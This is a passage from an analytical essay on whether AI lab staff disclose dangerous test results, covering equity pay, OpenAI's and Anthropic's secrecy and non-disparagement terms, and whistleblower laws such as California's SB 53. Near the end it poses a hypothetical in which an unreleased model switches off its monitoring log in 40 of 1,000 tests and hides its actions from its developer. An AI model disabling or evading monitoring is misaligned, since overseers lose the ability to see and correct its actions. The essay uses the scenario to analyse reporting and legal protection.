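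Google and Meta staff may have taken a slightly bigger risk. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, though senior people at both companies had signed. akrolsmir's copy of the list shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous. They may have disliked publicity, but some may have doubted that their employer's approval would last.

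The 2024 letter, which criticised the signers' own industry for silencing staff, had only 13 signatures. Alarming incidents occurred in the two years between the letters, so the labs' approval can't be the only reason for the difference in signatures.

A few of the July signers did go further. Coxon was one, as were Hubinger, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who all gave public warnings in September while still in their jobs. That month Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". If it attracts members, it will be a better test than the letter of whether staff will defy their employers, because it asks them to pressure the companies they work for.

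### What reporters can learn from insiders

A reporter who knows one insider can ask for an introduction to another. In the New York Times story, nine people said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met to discuss the Hugging Face hack, and six said workers were urging executives to pause. Reporters also make themselves easy to contact, as Nolan does by including her details for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in her *Fortune* articles.

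Open secrets help reporters because the source doesn't have to work at the lab involved. In the invented network, someone at lab C could describe lab A's test result. Lab A's investigators would start with the people who had access to the result, and the source isn't one of them. The source also never signed a contract with lab A, although trade-secret law might still apply. The reporter could then ask someone at lab A to confirm a specific claim, which takes less courage than volunteering it.

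But only one of the twelve people telling the story saw the result, and if that person misread it, the reporter would hear the same mistake twelve times. Calling around a small community is a good check only when people learned about the event separately. People at labs B and C also have no documents to give the reporter.

Even insiders who speak on the record may give few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that an organiser of the 2024 letter had made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, about Microsoft's testing of a model. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that secrecy agreements might explain the lack of detail.

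### Whether friends criticise one another

Friendship can also make people slow to criticise. Someone who criticises a lab may be criticising a former manager, a housemate or a person whose reference they will need. The critic and the people criticised may also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported both MATS and Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits in OpenAI's pilot of outside evaluation. Guidelight develops standards for labs and helped organise a letter whose wording OpenAI says it helped shape. None of this proves that anyone held back, but a critic who stayed quiet to protect a friendship would leave no evidence.

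Members of this community do criticise one another in public, sometimes harshly. In March 2025 Brundage praised most of an OpenAI post on safety but accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2", an early model, in a "concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). The next month 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees (Fortune, 2025). Adler, the MATS mentor, argues in an essay listed in Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler* that OpenAI's investigation of its agents' hacking left major questions unanswered.

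These examples only partly answer the objection. All three critics had left OpenAI, and Markov worked for a competitor. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes until Coxon resigned. Anthropic may have deserved fewer, or people with friends there may have been more reluctant to speak. Coxon then criticised both of his former employers. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed some of his claims without leaving the company, and added that employees in more senior positions were more worried.

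So close ties don't silence everyone. But these critics attacked the labs' decisions, their leaders or the direction of the industry. Someone who published a test result that a friend at another lab had described in private would also betray that friend, who might lose their job. The rest of the community would probably find the betrayal much harder to forgive than the criticism.

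## Equity and the cost of speaking out

An engineer who loses their job for disclosing a test result can also lose millions of dollars. AI labs pay their staff largely in shares, whose value to an employee depends on keeping the job and on the company doing well. Paying staff this way discourages disclosure, even if a lab does it only to compete for staff.

### What staff own and when they can sell it

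OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) repeats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this average at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. Total stock pay equalled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. A few very large grants to star researchers probably pull the average well above what most employees get.

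Anthropic's staff have mostly held options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. On June 30, 2026, these options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's prospectus. Only $50.1 billion of that had vested, so if everyone had left that day, they would have lost about half.

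Startup shares typically vest over four years, so newer staff probably have the largest share of their equity still to earn. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 30, 2026, so at least 82% of its staff on that later date had been there for less than two years.

OpenAI used to make new staff wait a year before any of their shares vested, but it ended the wait in December 2025 (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Under the old rule, an employee with a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years would have left with nothing if OpenAI fired them after 11 months. Now they would leave with about $0.9 million. A new employee therefore has slightly less to lose by speaking out early.

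Before a listing, staff sell their vested shares mainly through tender offers, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), though some arrange private sales. Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) gives the size of OpenAI's three recent offers. The Decoder describes the terms of the second in *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* and Anthropic's 2025 buyback in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

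| Offer | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | Company valued at $157 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Up to 20% of a person's shares and $2 million each, after two years at the company |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Up to $30 million each, for shares held at least two years |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share |
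| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | OpenAI bought the shares itself, at a valuation of $852 billion |

All the offers except perhaps the first were open to former employees, so leaving didn't automatically disqualify people. But the company decides when to hold an offer and who can take part, and someone who has criticised it may worry about being excluded from the next one.

### What one disclosure would cost

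Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested shares. If she discloses a bad test result, there is an 80% chance that the lab will dismiss her, and she will then lose the unvested shares. Her expected cost is:

0.8 × $3 million = $2.4 million

Suppose the lab can also take back vested shares, and there is a 90% chance that it will if she speaks. That adds 0.9 × $2 million, or $1.8 million, to her expected cost of speaking.

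| | Current employee | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares are safe | $2.4 million | $0 |
| The lab can take vested shares | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |

If a lab can take back vested shares, speaking out costs a current employee 75% more. This power matters even more for former employees, who would otherwise risk no shares by speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened former staff with this loss in its exit papers, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign them.

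Bad news can also reduce the value of the shares she keeps. If the disclosure lowers the share price by 10% and she keeps her vested shares, she can expect to lose another $0.26 million. That is small compared with the cost of dismissal, but her colleagues would lose money too. At June's values, a 10% fall would have cost holders of Anthropic's options about $10 billion in total. She might find it harder to face a friend who had to give up buying a house as a result than to accept her own loss.

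It's far from clear that one disclosure would move the share price that much, or that anyone could tell if it did. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and had fallen below the $83 offer price by the following Tuesday. That is a drop of more than 14% in less than a week.

The engineer can reduce her expected cost by waiting. If her $3 million vests evenly over three years, the expected cost of speaking out would be $1.6 million a year from now and $0.8 million in two years. Shares may therefore delay many disclosures without preventing them. But in two years, the lab could release the model and replace it. The lab may also give her new shares each year, so that the cost never falls much.

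A rising share price has the same effect. In April 2026, 100,000 unvested Anthropic shares were worth $2.6 million at the tender price, and in November they were worth $8.3 million at the offer price. An employee who decided in April to wait until speaking out would put less money at risk would have had about three times as much to lose by November, unless a good part of the shares had vested.

These sums leave out legal bills and lost salary, which would raise the cost, and a new grant from a rival, which would lower it. They also assume that the lab knows who spoke. If she leaks anonymously and the lab has only a one in four chance of identifying her, her expected loss of unvested shares falls from $2.4 million to $0.6 million. That would give her a strong financial reason to stay anonymous, although outsiders may find an anonymous source harder to believe.

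### What studies of accounting fraud found

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect in companies that misreported their finances. They studied stock options granted to employees below top management. Companies granted more of these options while they were misreporting than they did in other years, and more than similar companies did. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

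In a discussion published with the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan (2016) calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and says more research is needed to rule out other explanations. For example, a fast-growing company short of cash might pay its staff in options and also be under more pressure to exaggerate its profits. Its options and its misreporting would then rise together even if no manager was trying to buy silence. The link between larger grants and fewer allegations is harder to explain this way, but it could reflect other differences between the companies, such as how easily staff could notice the misreporting.

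High stock pay at a lab is even weaker evidence that the lab means to silence anyone, because competition for the same few researchers is an obvious reason to pay so much. But the shares have the same effect on an employee's decision whether to speak out, whatever the lab's reason for granting them.

Options can also create a stronger incentive than shares. Suppose an employee can buy shares at $83 and the market price is $97.17. A 15% fall would take the price to about $82.60, and the option would no longer be worth exercising. But staff can exercise Anthropic's older options for $2.89 on average, so a 15% fall in the share price takes only slightly more than 15% off the value of those options. The studies of ordinary stock options may therefore overstate how much a fall in price would worry Anthropic's longest-serving staff.

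Money can also encourage people to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

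### Rich enough to speak

Once an employee has sold shares, the lab can't easily get the money back. About 75 people each sold the maximum of $30 million in OpenAI's October 2025 offer. If the engineer in the example owned nothing except her shares, an expected loss of $2.4 million would be 48% of her wealth. If she also had $30 million in the bank, it would be about 7%. With that money she could also stop working, so a threat to her career would matter less.

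This effect may be weaker than it looks. People who stay at a lab after making $30 million presumably stay for something other than money, such as interesting work or influence over the technology, and they could lose that by speaking out. They also tend to be senior, and may have unvested grants worth much more than $3 million. There is no public count of how many people who sold shares in a tender offer later left or criticised their lab.

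Many employees passed up the chance to sell their shares early. Anthropic's 2026 tender was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some staff preferred to wait for the listing. Those who waited gained on paper, since the offer price was more than three times the tender price. An employee who expects the shares to keep rising will feel that dismissal costs more than today's share price implies.

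Anthropic's management seems to worry about how equity affects people. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) repeats an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would not be happy. Others may be less honest, since some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get hired. The question is also easier than the one a whistleblower faces, because candidates are asked about accepting a loss that management chose, while a whistleblower would be causing a loss that management was trying to avoid.

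### Shares promised to charity

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, although they can revoke the pledges. According to Dagens PS, more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through the organisation Giving What We Can.

A pledge to donate shares can reduce how much an employee personally loses by speaking out. If the engineer had promised 80% of her shares to charity, only $0.48 million of her expected $2.4 million loss would be money she had planned to keep. The other $1.92 million would come out of her donations. But people who pledge most of their wealth probably care a lot about what it would pay for. If she meant to buy anti-malaria bed nets, she may expect speaking out to harm the children who would have slept under them. Anthropic also matches gifts of shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's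 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so the charities could lose more than she does.

A 10% pledge changes less, because the employee would still bear about 90% of the loss. Some people also won't keep their pledges. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, on "value drift", in which people gradually stop caring about the causes they once meant to support.

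Donations from lab staff could also affect the outside groups that would hear about a risk finding. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has noted that its employees could become a major source of money for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. A nonprofit that relies on these donors might hesitate to publicise a finding that would lower the value of their shares. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Several other AI safety nonprofits had no published policy on donations from lab staff. Transformer also has a stake in this, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, funds AI safety work and hopes to attract more donors.

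### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on June 1, 2026, according to its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. With private sales of shares, the company raised more than $107 billion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), and the offer price valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

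OpenAI also filed confidentially for an IPO in June. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) report in *OpenAI files for IPO* that the company thinks a listing could take some time, because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out while it is private. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the earliest likely date at 2027. Until OpenAI lists, its staff still depend mainly on tender offers to sell their shares.

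Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the day the company listed, and can sell another 35% after it publishes its results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a staged release lasting up to a year, with the founders generally waiting longest. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they have a good reason to avoid trouble before then. If money is what keeps people at Anthropic quiet, more of them will probably leave or speak out after that.

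Most staff will later need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. They can set one up only during a five-day period around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. Someone who just misses one period could wait about five months to sell. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, says the plans could let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, because staff can't rush to sell after hearing it. If she is right, more people inside the company may learn about bad test results.

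The plans could even give some employees a reason to want a finding published. A trading plan generally protects someone from a charge of insider trading only if they adopted it before they learned the inside information. An employee who knows about a hidden result that would move the share price may therefore be unable to arrange a safe sale until the company discloses it. They could then sell, though probably at a lower price.

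A listing also gives employees legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If this protection cut the engineer's chance of dismissal from 80% to 40%, her expected cost would fall from $2.4 million to $1.2 million. It generally doesn't cover someone who sends test records to a newspaper.

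The law also protects her only if she reasonably believes the company broke one of the laws it covers. Hiding a dangerous test result isn't fraud in itself. She would have a much better case if Anthropic told investors its safeguards worked reliably while its own tests showed they didn't. The company warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than people's means of overseeing it. That makes it harder to argue that Anthropic hid the general danger from investors, though a company can still mislead them by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

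She might also earn a reward under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers 10% to 30% of what the government collects to someone whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties for breaking securities law. These rewards cover private companies too, but a listed company makes many more statements to investors that could turn out to be false. The government would have to collect between $8 million and $24 million for a certain reward to match an expected cost of $2.4 million, or between $32 million and $96 million if she had a one in four chance of receiving it. She would lose her shares soon after speaking, while a reward could take years to arrive.

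## Secrecy contracts and whistleblower law

Securities law mainly helps employees who report fraud against investors. Whether they can safely disclose anything else depends on the contracts they signed and on whistleblower laws, most of which predate the AI labs.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

By 2017 at the latest, OpenAI was asking people who left to promise not to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the terms. The non-disparagement clause lasted for life, and a secrecy clause made people keep the agreement itself confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable without limit for any damages OpenAI suffered. If people employed after 2019 refused to sign, OpenAI threatened to take back their vested shares or stop them from selling.

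Staff generally saw these terms only when they were leaving, after they had earned the shares. If they had known earlier, they could have negotiated or worked somewhere else.

The secrecy clause also made former employees' silence misleading. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 30 of them have serious criticisms, and 28 of those 30 sign the contract. An outsider who hears from two critics will probably assume the other 98 are satisfied, and nobody who signed can explain why that is wrong.

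It is less clear how much of the agreement OpenAI could have enforced. The post first described it as forbidding anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include supporting a new regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause only stopped people from stealing business relationships, and its writers conceded that he might be right. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, signed the agreement and later got legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. But someone who can't afford a lawsuit may still obey an unenforceable clause.

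Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, risking shares that Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. The secrecy clause therefore didn't bind him, and he could speak openly about what OpenAI had asked of him. Vox reported the terms in May. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the threat. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take vested shares. OpenAI soon began writing to former staff to release them.

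OpenAI did not release everyone on the same terms. It told some people by email that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. For others, it cancelled only the non-disparagement clause and a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff, which left the secrecy clause in place. One person who had worked there in 2017 noticed that they could now criticise OpenAI but had to ask its permission to say it had ever forbidden them to. Barnes pointed out that an email might not be a valid release, since the agreement required both sides to sign any change.

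### A secret that hundreds of people kept

The LessWrong post included an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that over 500 people may have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Some people on the list later worked in AI policy or on safety evaluations, including at government institutes. The post raised the concern that these people were judging a company they had promised not to criticise.

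Grimes's formula can roughly estimate how likely each person was to expose the terms. If 500 people left at an even pace over the seven years to 2024, they knew the terms for about 1,750 person-years in total. A 50% chance of exposure in that time implies that each person had about a 0.04% chance per year of exposing them. That is roughly a hundred times the rate for PRISM and somewhat above the rate for the FBI's forensic staff, yet the terms stayed out of the news for about seven years. The true rate would be higher if most people left towards the end, which is likely because OpenAI grew quickly.

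Some people who signed the agreement did not understand it. Barnes is "pretty sure" it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her shares. Many current employees, who had the most bargaining power, knew nothing about the agreement and so had no reason to object.

This case is still evidence against relying on lab staff to expose what their managers hide. The people who knew had already left, many of them were worried about AI, and many knew one another. We may not be able to infer much from it about risk findings, though, because a person who keeps quiet about an unfair contract might be much more willing to speak up about a model that can help someone build a biological weapon.

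### Anthropic's severance terms

In summer 2024 a LessWrong user, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. The user had not heard of the company threatening anyone's vested shares. Several people replied that they had never signed such an agreement, including a current employee who had just reread their contract. These replies were weak evidence against the claim, because OpenAI's staff hadn't found the terms in their employment contracts either.

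Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed part of the claim. He said that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. He added that the company had started removing the terms in June, that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

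Anthropic's arrangement was much milder than OpenAI's, because severance pay is money the employee doesn't yet have. A company can reasonably want to settle quietly with someone it has fired, but it can do that without requiring them to stay silent about safety or to keep that requirement secret. Anthropic began removing the terms only after OpenAI's had become a scandal. The post that prompted McCandlish's reply wasn't backed by documents, but it got a quick admission, perhaps because so many Anthropic employees read the forum and were asking about the terms.

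### Whether the contracts silence people

Barnes says fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, but she thinks signing had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She also says many researchers, herself included, have felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a small circle.

She blames three other things more than the non-disparagement clause. Non-disclosure agreements already cover anything a person saw inside the company. Labs can also punish people informally, for example by collaborating with them less or making life harder for friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. This is one person's view, but she has signed the agreement, left the company and run an organisation that depends on labs for access. If she is right,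 OpenAI's retreat freed former staff to give more warnings but did little to make risk findings public.

Some broader evidence suggests that secrecy contracts keep people quiet. Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr compared reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, from before and after the laws, in those states and elsewhere, focusing on industries where such agreements are common. After the laws, workers posted more negative reviews and were less likely to hide details about themselves. This suggests that the agreements had been suppressing criticism, including some that they may not have legally covered. The effect on risk findings could be smaller, because disclosing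 a lab's test results is much riskier than reviewing a bad boss.

People who care about AI safety may also take these contracts more seriously than others. In the discussion about Anthropic, one commenter who opposed the company's work still worried that the source had broken a promise. The commenter valued people's ability to trust one another with secrets. This attitude benefits a lab even if it never sues anyone.

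### The four demands of the 2024 letter

The open letter on the right to warn came out less than three weeks after Vox's first story. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter asked labs to commit to four principles:

1. The lab will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
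2. It will set up an anonymous process for raising concerns inside and outside the company.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI's retreat partly met the first demand. The fourth would do the most to make risk findings public, because only it covers releasing confidential facts to the public. It is also the hardest for a lab to accept, because an employee could decide that the other processes had failed when managers had listened and disagreed, and a disclosure can't be undone.

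Barnes likes a narrower idea from Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would mark specific public statements, and employees could anonymously add public caveats or contradictions. If a lab had promised to pause development when a model reached some level of ability, staff could add a note to the promise saying that a model had already reached that level. This would expose a false statement without anyone having to release a document. It would work only if the lab couldn't delete the comments or trace them.

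Labs have been slow to publish even their ordinary procedures for handling staff concerns. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the labs it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit terms. When a lab doesn't publish its policy, outsiders can't check who investigates a complaint or whether staff can take it to a regulator.

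### Dangerous but legal

American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report illegal acts, and releasing a model that failed a safety test may not be illegal.

California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. It doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, and it doesn't cover contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Labs often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, so the law doesn't protect some of the people who see a failure first.

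New York's law is broader because it also covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Other industries show that such rules can work. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, whether or not it breaks a law. California has similar protections in health care, which also cover patients who report unsafe care.

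### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year.

SB 53 partly closes the gap for a group it calls covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger even if nothing illegal has happened. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm in one of a few ways:

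- by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

This excludes many harms, including a cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out, however large, and a fault that kills hundreds of people one at a time. An engineer also can't easily tell whether a strange test result could lead to 51 casualties or only 49, and the institute worries that this uncertainty will put people off reporting.

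It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before reporting.

The law also gives all employees a different protection that may matter more for secrecy. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and they must follow their own published safety plans. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Any employee who reasonably believes a company has broken one of these rules can report it to the government, with protection from retaliation. An Exxon scientist who heard the chief executive contradict the company's own climate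 research had no such rule to cite, but at an AI lab, a public statement that contradicts private findings can now be a violation that an employee can report.

Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for internal reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that the person who reports must get monthly updates, and that officers and directors must see quarterly summaries. Directors could find it harder to claim that nobody had told them. The company must also remind all employees of their rights in writing every year.

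The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee can also sue for damages, which probably worries a lab more than the fine. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the law does not address taking back shares, which OpenAI had threatened to do a year earlier.

### How the bill narrowed

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Early drafts also covered board members. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, amendments limited the protections to employees with safety responsibilities. When a reporter asked Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, about the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details.

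Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave two reasons for narrowing it: if too many people have protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and labs want to keep their trade secrets. The first has some merit, since a disgruntled employee could present an ordinary complaint as a safety report. But a broader law would have put few trade secrets at risk, because the protected reports go to managers and government officials, not to competitors or the press.

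The law protects covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, even before any harm has occurred. The Institute for Law & AI also reads it this way. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it says the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred, though it allows an exception for someone who predicts a catastrophe. Its criticism does hold for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which require that someone has already suffered harm. The high threshold for harm is a better reason to criticize the law.

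In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and informing staff of their rights. Informing staff matters because employees can't use a protection they don't know about.

### Rules in Washington, Europe and London

An older Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule limits secrecy contracts. It forbids anyone to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from his office. The rule covers only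 reports to the SEC about securities law, so a lab can still enforce its contract against an employee who gives a test result to a newspaper.

The European Union's whistleblower directive is more generous in some ways, as it covers contractors and protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI and a lab could punish one for what the other disclosed. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It still covers only reports of breaches of EU law, and it would probably do little for someone whose job is in California.

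British law covers Google DeepMind's London staff. It protects workers who speak up when they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if no one is breaking the law. An employment contract cannot take away this protection. Going to the press is harder to justify than going to a regulator, but the law allows it in some circumstances.

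### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

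Staff could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager. Someone fired for reporting could get their job back, with double their lost pay and compensation for other losses. They would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

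The wording about dangers is weak because it applies only if the lab has also failed to respond appropriately to the danger. A lab that has opened an investigation or asked for more tests could argue that it is responding. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response is inadequate, but she would have to judge that knowing only part of what managers are doing.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, another release from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).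 A single senator can block this quick procedure, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on November 5.

Congress had not finished the defence bill by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the amendment may still have a chance. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and many of them have promised to investigate AI companies.

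Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state protections. It would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November so that it would override only weaker state laws. It is unclear what would happen to the whistleblower parts of SB 53.

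### Who may tell whom about a failed test

At the invented lab, an unreleased model switched off its log in 40 of 1,000 tests. Suppose the lab is in California, is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply, and does nothing about the result. Three people know about it: an engineer on the safety team, a programmer who works on the lab's app, and a contractor who helped run the tests.

The safety engineer is almost certainly a covered employee. She can tell her manager, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if she reasonably believes the result points to a catastrophic risk. Forty missing logs may not be enough to support that belief. She would have a stronger case if the same model had also broken into a computer network, because she could then describe how it might cause great damage unobserved.

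The programmer probably has no protection for reporting only the danger. But if the lab has published a report saying that the model never interferes with monitoring, and that statement is misleading about a catastrophic risk, the lab has probably broken the law, and the programmer can report that to a government agency. The contractor has no protection under SB 53 in either case, unless a court decides that someone on a long full-time contract counts as an employee.

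| Who wants to tell the government | SB 53, if the lab has broken no law | SB 53, if the lab has published a misleading report | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| App programmer | Probably not | Yes | The same |
| Contractor | No | No | The same |

Whether a lab must report a problem also depends on how the lab discovered it. If the model hid what it was doing from the lab during ordinary work, this could be a critical safety incident, which the lab must report to the state. The lab doesn't have to report the same behaviour if it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. A careful lab, which finds its worst results through such tests, could therefore have fewer of them to report.

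The engineer also has to decide what to bring. Federal trade-secret law lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. If the lab has published a misleading report, she can probably hand over the test records. If the test result shows a danger but she doesn't suspect a violation, she would be safer describing the result and letting the official ask the lab for the records. In either case, she should see a lawyer first.

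Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect any of the three if they went to a newspaper. The public may not hear much from the government either. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and reports from covered employees from the state's public records law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027. These summaries need not name the lab or give the 40 in 1,000 figure.

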